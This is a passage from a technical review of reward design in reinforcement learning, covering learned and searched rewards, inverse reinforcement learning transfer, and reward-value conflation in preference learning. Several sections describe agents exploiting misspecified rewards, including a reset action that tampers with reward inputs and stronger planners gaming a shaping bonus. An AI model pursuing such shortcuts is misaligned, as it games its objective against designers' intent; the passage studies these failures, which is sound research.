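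The learned reward was compared with two methods that pass on a policy, MAML and RL². MAML finds starting parameters from which a policy can adapt to a new task after a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy that receives the lifetime's history and adapts through its memory, without further changes to its parameters. When nothing about the agent changed, RL² did better than the learned reward, because its policy had already learned how to move around the grid and what to look for, while the agent with the learned reward had to start by moving at random. By the end of its lifetime, that agent did about as well as RL², and it outperformed MAML.

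With reversed controls, both policy methods did badly. Neither could be applied when the agent had extra actions or a different learning algorithm. This supports the view that rewards carry over to new agents more easily than policies. However, both policies had been trained with only one set of controls. If RL² had been trained on many control layouts, it might have learned to test what each action did first, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

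### A reward, or a learning algorithm?

Zheng and colleagues say that their method can be seen as an instance of RL². In RL², a recurrent network turns the lifetime's history directly into the next action. In their method, the network instead turns the history into rewards, which change the policy that picks the action. To derive the meta-gradient, they treat the agent's changing policy as a single rule for acting on the whole history, with the reward network's parameters as the settings to adjust.

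This raises the question of whether the network is a reward function in the usual sense, since much of what we would normally call learning takes place inside it. In Random ABC, for example, the fact that A is worth 0.2 and C is worth 0.1 applies only to the current lifetime. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the agent's value function stored such local facts. Here the reward network stores them in its memory, alongside the lasting facts in its parameters. After the first two episodes, it compares A with C and starts rewarding trips to the better object, so the agent only has to follow the rewards.

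The network also needs the true reward as an input at every step. Without it, the network can't determine whether A or C is better, so a designer can't use the network to replace a true reward that is hard or impossible to measure.

The learned function can still reasonably be called a reward, because it influences the agent only through one number per step, which the agent's own algorithm turns into behaviour. This is why a Q-learning agent could use it. Its dependence on history isn't unusual for a reward, since a count-based bonus also depends on everywhere the agent has been.

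The experiments are strong evidence that a stream of rewards can carry complex knowledge, including when to explore and when to stop. They are much weaker evidence that an ordinary reward function, which is a fixed rule about states or events, can do the same. The version without history comes closest to such a rule, and it did poorly. The researchers didn't test a network that receives the history without the true rewards, which would have helped separate lasting knowledge, such as the need for a key, from what the network learns during a lifetime.

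### Learning the whole update rule

A learned reward is one part of a learning algorithm, and researchers can learn the rest too. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the learned rewards, trained a network to serve as the agent's *update rule*, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the agent's parameters. This rule determines both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions, so the agent doesn't need a value function in the usual sense.

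According to Goldie and colleagues, this network's inputs are the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the action taken, and the agent's own predictions before and after the action, but not the state. The reward network in Key-Box could learn that keys matter because it received the state, which included the key's location. An update rule without the state can't refer to keys, but for the same reason it can work in games that look completely different. A reward is therefore suited to holding facts about a family of tasks, and an update rule to holding facts about how to learn.

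Oh and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach at Google DeepMind. In their method, DiscoRL, a large population of agents play different games and share one network that defines how they learn. Meta-gradients improve this network according to how well the agents perform. Each agent also makes predictions with no preset meaning, and the network determines what they come to represent. Some turned out to signal upcoming large rewards, or how varied the agent's actions would soon be.

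The researchers derived a first rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games. The rules beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and they improved as the researchers added more varied and complex games. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours.

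DeepMind released Disco103, and other researchers have since tried it under new conditions:

- Gaspard trained small agents on six tasks for four million steps each. DQN, a hand-designed Q-learning agent with a neural network, had the higher average score on four tasks and Disco103 on two. The agents were much smaller than those in DeepMind's experiments and trained for less time, so this mainly shows that the rule's advantage has limits.
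- *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reversed the controls partway through training in Breakout. Agents with the discovered rule scored 9.8 on average before the change and had recovered to 8.8 by the end. Agents with A2C and PPO, another standard policy-gradient method, ended at 5.2 and 5.3.
- Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used the rule for agents that learn alongside a partner. In a cooperative cooking game, these agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for a standard method. But in short navigation tasks, the team improved while the agent itself got slightly worse when paired with its original, untrained partner.

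The Breakout result resembles the reversed-controls test with learned rewards because neither a general update rule nor a reward about states encodes what each button does.

Gaspard also trained a new rule from scratch on 16 games made from random neural networks, with far less computing power. New agents trained with this rule did better than those trained with its untrained version, both on those 16 games and on ten others, though DQN still did better on most. Other researchers write the rules as program code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over update rules in this form, and Goldie and colleagues found that language models can come up with good algorithms after few trials if they start from one that already works.

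### Learned rewards beyond small worlds

Discovered update rules have scaled to large and varied games, but learned rewards that transfer to new agents, like those of the 2020 method, have not. That method transferred rewards only in grid worlds. LIRPG learned rewards from Atari images but didn't transfer them to new agents. More recent searches use much simpler rewards. For instance, in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used small grid worlds and searched over just twelve numbers that define four innate drives.

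*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses simple rewards to train much larger agents, namely language models. A small model, the *proposer*, writes a formula that combines four hand-written checks. Each formula serves as the reward for training a larger model, and the proposer's reward is that model's success rate on held-back tasks. After several rounds, the researchers discard the trained models and use the best formula to train a new model from the original starting point, so only the reward passes to the new learner, as in the 2020 experiments.

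They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on MATH, a collection of maths problems. For ALFWorld, the first check, g₁, is 1 if the model completes the task. The other three, g₂ to g₄, score its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt, according to whether each action fits the purpose the model stated for it. One formula the proposer found was

reward = g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3

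It gives extra reward for well-scored steps early, but penalises them near the end. The checks for maths are different, and include whether the answer is correct and in the right format. The table gives success rates for new models. Its ALFWorld figures cover two types of task that were absent from training.

| Reward | ALFWorld, new task types | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 29.7% | 59.1% |
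| Plain average of the four checks | 30.5% | 54.9% |
| Hand-designed reward for reasoning steps | 56.3% | Not tested |
| Learned formula | 65.0% | 60.5% |

The learned formula more than doubled the success rate on the new household tasks. The plain average of the same checks hardly helped, so the way the formula combined them evidently mattered. In maths the gain was small, presumably because checking the final answer already provides a good reward.

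The proposer's training also mattered. In a separate test on school maths problems, a reward based on success alone reached 75.8%, a random search over the same kinds of formula reached 76.5%, and a much larger language model that proposed formulas without further training reached 77.2%. The trained proposer reached 79.2%.

The search was better at rejecting bad formulas than at ranking good ones. Over the first four rounds of one ALFWorld run, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.87, mainly because the proposer stopped writing formulas that failed. In the fourth round it wrote the same formula three times, and the models trained on it scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Small differences between working formulas could therefore be due to chance. The search also took a lot of compute, since it needed between 40 and 128 training runs to find one reward.

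These formulas are much closer to ordinary reward functions than the recurrent network was. They have no memory of earlier attempts, so they can't encourage a model to try something once and then stop. They also contain less learned knowledge, because people wrote the checks and the search found only how to combine them. Cheng and colleagues also tried using a different formula for each stage of training, which raised the success rate on the new household tasks to 76.4%. This fits the earlier argument that the best reward changes as the learner improves.

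## When does a reward still work for a new agent or a new environment?

The knowledge in a reward is useful only while it is true, so the corridor robot's extra reward for moving right became harmful once the charger moved. A designer who wrote the reward can check whether that knowledge is still true. This is harder when an algorithm inferred the reward from behaviour or found it by search, because nobody knows exactly which facts it encodes.

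### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. A new agent can then train on that reward in a different environment. For example, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track so that a car can learn to drive on city streets.

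Any behaviour fits many rewards. Suppose an expert drives the corridor robot and presses Right in every cell. A reward of 1 for reaching the charger explains this, but so does a reward of 10, or a penalty for pressing Left. Even a reward of 0 for everything fits, since it makes every policy equally good. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that no amount of data can distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

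Many methods therefore assume that the expert sometimes picks a worse action, but less often the worse the action is. The frequency of each mistake then shows how bad it is, which rules out the reward of 0 for everything. But this still leaves many possible rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) explains that the observer can't distinguish the true reward from the true reward plus potential-based shaping.

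Skalse and colleagues describe two more changes to a reward function that can leave behaviour the same. The first changes how reward is divided among a move's possible outcomes. If a move has two equally likely outcomes, a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 1 for both. In a new environment where the first outcome happens nine times in ten, the move would be worth 1.8 under the first reward but still 1 under the second. The second changes the reward for a move that is impossible in the old environment, which can have any value. If an engineer later installs a lift from cell 1 to cell 5, the inferred reward for using it could be anything.

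This matters only when the environment changes. If a new agent trains in the same environment, these rewards all lead to the same best behaviour.

### A reward that has absorbed the old wiring

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment only if the extra reward depends on the cell the robot actually reaches. Shaping causes trouble here because an inferred reward may attach the same numbers to the buttons instead.

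An algorithm could infer either of these two rewards from the corridor expert. The first depends only on whether the robot arrives in cell 5. The second uses the true values as potentials, as in the earlier shaping example, but assigns the resulting numbers to the buttons.

| Press, with the old wiring | State-only reward | Reward for particular moves |
|---|---|---|
| Right in cells 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
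| Right in cell 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Left in cell 1 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Left in cell 2 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Left in cell 3 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Left in cell 4 | 0 | −0.19 |

With the old wiring, pressing Right everywhere is best under both rewards, and the robot learns it sooner from the second.

Now the engineer swaps the buttons, so the robot has to press Left four times to reach the charger. Under the state-only reward, pressing Left four times still has a return of 0.729 and is still the best policy. Under the second reward, it has a return of about −0.49, while pressing Right against the wall forever has a return of 0. The best policy under the second reward therefore never charges the robot, and more training can't fix that, because the reward has in effect become a copy of the old policy.

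### Separating the goal from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, AIRL, to keep the two apart. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and rewards the agent for moves that look like the expert's. As the agent improves, the classifier has to find subtler differences. Its score for a move from s to s′ has a fixed form:

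f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g depends only on the current state, and the other two terms are potential-based shaping. After training, the designer keeps g as the reward and discards h. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then in theory g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

Fu and colleagues tested inferred rewards in a maze where a wall had forced the expert to go round on the left, moving the wall so that the only way round was on the right. Agents trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while rewards that could also depend on actions encouraged the old, blocked route. In another test, they disabled and shrank the front legs of a four-legged robot that had learned to run. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. It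 scored 130.3, well above the −58.8 of a policy copied from the expert but far below the 315.5 from training on the true reward.

For the theorem to hold, the reward must depend only on the state, and the old environment must also satisfy a condition that Fu and colleagues call *decomposability*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all the states.

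The corridor meets this condition only because pressing Left in cell 1 leaves the robot where it is. Suppose cell 1 had no Left button, so that every press moved the robot between odd and even cells. Suppose also that the robot got an extra 0.9 for each press in an odd cell and −1 for each press in an even one. These extra rewards would cancel exactly on every route to the charger, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so an observer could never detect them. If the engineer then added a Wait button, the robot could wait in cell 1 forever for a return of 9, and would never charge.

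Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the decomposability condition overly idealised and replace it with a condition on the matrix of transition probabilities. They attribute AIRL's transfer failures mainly to unstable training, not to the framework itself.

A state-only reward also can't express a true reward that depends on actions, such as a penalty for the electricity each press uses. For those tasks, designers need another way to narrow down the candidate rewards.

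### Demonstrations from more than one environment

One way to learn a reward that still works in a new environment is to watch experts pursue the same goal in two environments. The changes to the reward that leave behaviour unaffected differ between the environments, so fitting both sets of behaviour rules out more candidate rewards. Earlier work proved that two suitably different environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows the experts' policies exactly.

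Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this can fail badly when the observer has only a limited number of demonstrations. In their example, the expert prefers state 1 to state 0, but its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and almost none in the second, so it acts almost at random in both. The opposite reward, which favours state 0, explains this behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on that reward heads for the wrong state.

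So a demonstration tells an observer about the reward only to the extent that the expert's choices have consequences. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two environments differ in what they hide by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and prove that

loss in any new environment ≤ constant × ε / sin²(θ/2)

where ε is how far the experts fall short of the best behaviour under the inferred reward. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times worse. A reward inferred from a single environment has a guarantee only for environments close to the original. These are worst-case bounds, and the constant can be very large.

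In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations, since changing a simulator's settings is often easier than getting more of an expert's time. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then selects the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The expert gives a demonstration there, the algorithm updates its estimate, and the process repeats.

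They tested it on sets of ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In a uniformly diverse set, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In an arbitrarily diverse set, some environments were similar and others very different. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments. The table gives these losses multiplied by 100:

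| What the new agent used | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments chosen after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows count against the idea that rewards transfer better than policies. A reward inferred from one environment did worse than copying the expert. These rewards could assign a separate number to every action in every state, so they could also encode the old environment's dynamics.

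In a second test with 100 small mazes, choosing the mazes from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary cells.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. A new environment adds a second source of loss, from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce it. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the tests used only worlds small enough to solve exactly. The version without a warm-up did best but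 lacks the guarantee.

If designers already know the target environment, they can account for it when inferring the reward. Hao and colleagues first pick one reward from the family that fits by fixing its average in each state under a reference policy. This identifies a single reward, but it is the correct one only if the assumption behind the choice is true. They then compare inferring the reward before training on it with solving both problems together. The first method carries any inference error directly into the new task. The second cancels the main effect of one kind of error, although errors from limited data remain. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

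Sometimes the dynamics and the reward stay the same and only the agent's view changes, as when a robot gets a new camera. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins et al., 2026) trained policies whose only inputs were recent rewards and actions. A policy trained on a racing game seen from above could drive immediately in a 3D version, because neither input had changed. Such policies reached between 66% and 95% of the performance of policies that knew the state. They work only if the reward changes informatively at nearly every step, so they illustrate how much task information a detailed reward can carry. But this method transfers the policy, which needs the reward as an input for as long as it runs.

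### A search over four drives

A reward found by search has a similar problem, since its designers know only how well it worked in the environments they used for the search. Metoyer tested such rewards in other environments using MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent sees the 7×7 area in front of it and has to find keys, open doors and reach goals. Metoyer published the protocol, including the tests for the final evaluation, before the search began.

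Each candidate reward had four *needs*, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. A need h starts each episode at 0.5 and can refill over time, and the matching event reduces it. The agent's total drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

and its extra reward at each step is the fall in V. The search chose each need's weight w, the size of the reduction and the refill rate, which makes the twelve numbers mentioned earlier. For instance, the best reward gave picking things up a weight of 0.632. The first pickup reduced that need from 0.5 to 0, for a reward of 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. The need never refilled, so later pickups earned nothing.

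Metoyer tried 120 candidates with CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates on the region around its best candidates so far, and 120 drawn at random. Every candidate trained new PPO agents on two tasks. Metoyer then retested the top three from each method and kept one, and trained 20 new agents per task with each of the two winners. The held-out task, KeyCorridorS3R2, played no part in the search. The score is the average success rate over the whole of training, or *learning-curve area*, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher:

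| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| With a novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| With the best random candidate | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| With the best CMA-ES candidate | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| With a hand-designed reward | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward clearly beat the three rewards above it in the table, as Metoyer had predicted. The knowledge it stored was evidently general enough to help with a new layout. Still, by the end, only four of the 20 agents trained with it succeeded at least 90% of the time.

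The hand-designed reward got all 20 agents to that level. On this task, it counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door, so it contained the designer's knowledge of which events mattered. On UnlockPickup, it had to use general events and did much worse than the searched reward. Metoyer suggests that in the held-out task, agents with the searched reward used up the reward for doors on the first door they opened, so none was left for the locked one. The study didn't test this explanation, and the two rewards also differed in that the hand-designed reward's needs refilled.

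The search may have found only a few simple facts. Good candidates tended to reward pickups and door openings and not to let either need refill. If these four yes-or-no choices were all that mattered, about one random candidate in 16 would get them right. This would explain why the two winners did about equally well on the training tasks. All three CMA-ES finalists also did worse with new random seeds, so their search scores were too high.

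The transfer result rests on one held-out task in a small world, and on one learning algorithm with one configuration.

### A shortcut the search never tried

Metoyer then gave new agents an extra action on DoorKey-8x8 that set all four needs to zero. The agent got the reward for the fall in drive without picking up or opening anything. The area under the learning curve fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with the task reward alone, and the number of agents that ended up solving the task fell from 20 to four.

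The reset changes one of the reward function's inputs but leaves the function intact. Tom Everitt and colleagues, whose terms Metoyer adopts, distinguish this from tampering with the function. A real-world equivalent might be a cleaning robot that covers its dirt sensor.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, had already found the same weakness in the hand-designed reward. With a reset action, two of 80 agents solved DoorKey-8x8, compared with 71 of 80 without it. This was surprising because the total reward from falls in drive over an episode can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75, however many times the agent presses reset, and solving the task earns up to 1 on top of that.

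Metoyer checked 200 layouts. In every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and then solving the task, while an agent that didn't solve it could earn at most 0.75. So the best policy under this reward still solves the task, and the agent failed because it didn't learn that policy.

The agents weren't obsessively pressing the button either, and in two of the four settings they pressed it less often than random play would. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six, and their choices stayed close to random. Presumably, once the needs are near zero, keys and doors bring almost no reward, so the reward no longer guides the agent. That would explain why it stopped helping, but not why agents did worse than with no extra reward.

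This kind of reward is nearly potential-based, with the negative of the drive as its potential. It lacks only the discount factor and the correction at the end of an episode. Like a poorly chosen potential, it can leave the optimal policy unchanged but still severely impair learning.

Charging for each press solved the problem:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
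| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

But a designer can only penalize a shortcut they know about, and the search could not find this one because no agent could press reset during it. Two candidates that differed only in how badly a reset would affect them would have received the same score. As Metoyer puts it, a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains." Villin and colleagues proved the same limit for demonstrations, where more data from the same environments can't provide information that is hidden in those environments.

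Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits and tasks that differ in structure in the search. That seems sensible, but the study didn't repeat the search with the reset available, so it is unclear whether any combination of the four drives would have helped the agent without leading it to exploit the reset.

### Stronger agents under an old reward

A new agent can also find shortcuts that already existed. Suppose the designer gives the corridor robot 0.5 for each move to the right and 1 for reaching the charger, and again forgets to penalise moves to the left. The robot has a perfect model and plans a fixed number of presses ahead.

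If it looks one or two presses ahead, it goes straight to the charger. In cell 4, pressing Right earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and ends the episode. With three presses, the robot could instead step back to cell 3 and then go right twice, which earns

0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.665

A robot that looks three presses ahead therefore steps back from cell 4 to cell 3. It then returns to cell 4, faces the same choice, and steps back again, so it never charges. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because reaching the charger later always looks better than reaching it now. A designer who tested this reward on the robot that looks two presses ahead would have seen perfect behaviour.

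According to Metoyer, Pan and colleagues showed in 2022 that more capable trained agents exploit misspecified rewards more, and that the change is sometimes abrupt, as it is here between two and three presses.

Metoyer's own experiments also show that greater capability doesn't always make things worse. In one comparison, agents received a fixed bonus every time they picked something up. All 20 learned to drop the key and pick it up again, about 297 times per episode, and received about 77 in bonuses. Solving the task gives a reward of at most 1, so a better learner would have no reason to stop.

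Under the hand-designed reward with quickly refilling needs, most agents on DoorKey-8x8 also kept picking up the key. This was a mistake even by their own reward, because their other needs went unmet and their average return was −0.94, while solving the task would have earned at least 0.97. On an easier task related to the held-out one, agents under the same kind of reward gave up the habit as they learned. At the fastest refill rate, the typical agent's pickups peaked at 28 per episode and fell to between one and two by the end of training, and all the agents solved the task.

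So a stronger agent should do better if the old reward's best policy is the one the designer wants, and worse if the weaker agent behaved well only because it couldn't find that policy. Metoyer trained only one kind of learner, so this prediction still needs a direct test with agents of different strengths. The designer can't tell which case applies from the old agent's record, since the two-press robot's record was perfect. In a grid world, the designer can check by having a program compute the best policy. In larger environments this is usually impossible, and the designer may learn what the best policy is only when a stronger agent finds it.

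## What happens when means are rewarded as if they were ends?

People choose some things as ends and others as means, and a program that learns rewards only from their choices can confuse the two. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she wants by watching what she chooses. She turns down ice cream and eats vegetables. She may like vegetables more, or she may prefer ice cream but think vegetables are healthier. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

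The same confusion can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's judgements of behaviour. In the usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The program then looks for the reward function that makes the person's choices most likely. This requires a model of how people choose, and if that model is wrong, the learned reward function can treat people's beliefs about means as part of the goal.

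### What people judge when they compare two clips

The models give each clip a score and turn the difference between scores into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of clip 1 − score of clip 2))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. What the models disagree about is the score.

The usual score is the *summed reward*, or partial return, which adds up the rewards within the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people don't judge clips this way. In one of its examples, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the clip of the car about to hit the wall has the higher summed reward.

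They propose *regret* instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. If every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V*(first state) − [rewards in the clip + V*(last state)]

where V* is the value under the best policy. Perfect behaviour has a regret of 0, and the clip's score is minus its regret. If outcomes are uncertain, the model corrects for luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even when the ticket wins.

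Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest a third score:

rewards in the clip + V(last state)

They call this the *bootstrapped return*. Here V is the future reward that the person expects after the clip ends, which may be wrong.

To compare the three, suppose the corridor robot loses 1 for every press until it reaches the charger, with no discounting. Cells 1 to 4 then have values of −4, −3, −2 and −1.

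| Clip | Summed reward | Minus regret | Reward plus expected future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, Right (cell 1 to 3) | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Left, Left (cell 3 to 1) | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Left, Right (cell 4 to 3 and back) | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Summed reward is the same for all these clips. The first clip, in which the robot makes no mistakes, does best on regret. The last clip does best on the third score because the robot ends next to the charger, although it wasted both presses.

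When Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a grid world, regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did. Policies derived from rewards learned with the regret model also served people's goals better. The main comparison was between those two models, so it does not show whether people consider where a clip starts, as regret requires, or only where it ends.

### When people are wrong about the means

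The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Marklund and Van Roy describe a case where this assumption fails, in which a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot stepping to the left edge, and another shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer the first clip.

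Now suppose the learner knows that the grid doesn't wrap round, and assumes that the person knows this too. It can then explain the person's approval of going left only by inferring a large reward for doing so, which makes the person's mistake about the route part of the robot's goal.

If a learner assumes the third score, it can instead infer that the person expects a lot of future reward from the left edge. It can then give that state a high V without changing the reward. This is possible because the reward counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, for example, V cancels out and any preference between them must come from the rewards.

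Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to go to the top right corner of a 5×5 grid. One knew the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. With about 15,000 choices between short clips, the program recovered the reward for both people, despite their different beliefs, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the expected future value was large, and faster when both clips ended in the same state. But the simulated people chose exactly according to the program's model of human choice, so the test shows only that the separation is possible.

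Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong score. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead the learner to a reward that ranks policies correctly. The two rows on regret are for an agent that knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes reward plus expected future value |
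|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward plus expected future value | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the safest, partly because the learner can set V to zero if people turn out to judge by summed reward. But no column helps when people judge by regret and misunderstand the environment.

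### Praise is not a reward to collect

People also mix up means and ends when they give rewards. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked whether teachers expect a learner to collect as much reward as possible or to treat each reward as a comment on its last action. They used a virtual animal-training task in which the two expectations lead to different feedback. Both experiments, one with isolated actions and one with an animal that learned over time, supported the view that teachers expect rewards to be treated as comments. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argued for the same view in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

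Suppose a trainer gives the corridor robot 1 for pressing Right and −0.5 for pressing Left. These numbers are clear and correct as comments, but as rewards to collect they have the same flaw as the earlier bonus for moving right, because the penalty for Left is so small that the robot still gains reward by pacing back and forth. According to Marklund and colleagues, Ho and colleagues found this kind of failure in a study where a learner that treated the feedback as ordinary reward had an incentive to remain in states that earned nothing.

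### Three states in which a small error is disastrous

The 2025 paper by Marklund and colleagues defines conflation exactly. A reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

where r is the true reward of each state and V* is its value under the best policy. The number β, the *degree of conflation*, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c, which is positive, and k only change the units, which doesn't affect which policy is best. If β is 0.1, the agent's reward is nine parts true reward to one part value.

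The paper evaluates policies by their average reward per step over unlimited time. V* therefore measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards than it would collect at the long-run average rate.

The central example has three states and two actions:

| State | True reward | If the agent chooses Move | If the agent chooses Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | It reaches the intermediate state with probability ε, and otherwise keeps waiting | It keeps waiting |
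| Intermediate | −1 | It reaches the goal | It remains there |
| Goal | M | It goes back to waiting | It goes back to waiting |

The designer wants the agent to reach the goal as often as possible, so the agent should always choose Move. If M is 20 and ε is 1/100, a round trip then takes 102 steps on average. The agent spends 100 of those steps waiting, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 per trip, or about 0.19 per step.

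Now suppose the agent's reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent there. Everything else stays the same.

| Behaviour | Agent's reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose Move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Go to the intermediate state and stay | 1 | −1 |
| Never leave the waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The best policy under the agent's reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever. This is the worst policy under the true reward, so even random choices would be better for the designer.

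The goal's reward is 20 times the intermediate state's, but the agent can collect it only once every 102 steps on average, while it can collect the intermediate state's reward of 1 on every step. A round trip takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and yields a total reward of 21, so staying yields more only if 1/ε + 2 is greater than 21, which means ε is below 1/19. If ε were larger than that, the agent would do what the designer wants.

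The failure also requires an agent that gives enough weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent would still go on to the goal, because a reward of 20 on the next step is worth more than a long series of rewards of 1. At 0.96, it would stay. The more far-sighted agent does worse, as did the corridor robot that looked three presses ahead.

Conflation can easily produce a reward like this one. The intermediate state has a true reward of −1, but its value is 18.6 higher than the waiting state's because the goal is one step away. Including a small fraction of that value in the reward is enough to outweigh the −1. The reward in the example corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and with these values of M and ε, any β above about 0.06 makes the agent stay.

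The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that is best under the conflated reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε to be less than a third of the minimum degree, and M to be greater than 9 divided by the square of that degree. With a degree of 0.1, M would have to exceed 900. The worked example fails at M = 20, so these conditions are much stricter than necessary.

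### How a learner can mistake value for reward

The second theorem describes a case in which the learned reward contains nothing but value. People judge clips by reward plus expected future value, but the learner assumes that they use summed reward. Each comparison is between two one-step clips that start in the same state s₀, with one ending in s and the other in s′. The person's choice depends on

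[r(s₀) + V(s)] − [r(s₀) + V(s′)] = V(s) − V(s′)

The learner explains the same choice by

[r̂(s₀) + r̂(s)] − [r̂(s₀) + r̂(s′)] = r̂(s) − r̂(s′)

The learned rewards of s and s′ must therefore differ by exactly as much as their values do. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, directly or indirectly, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, so β is 1 if V is correct.

The third theorem applies this to the three-state example. If people's expectations are correct, an agent that maximises the learned reward ends up with a true average of −1 whenever

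M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

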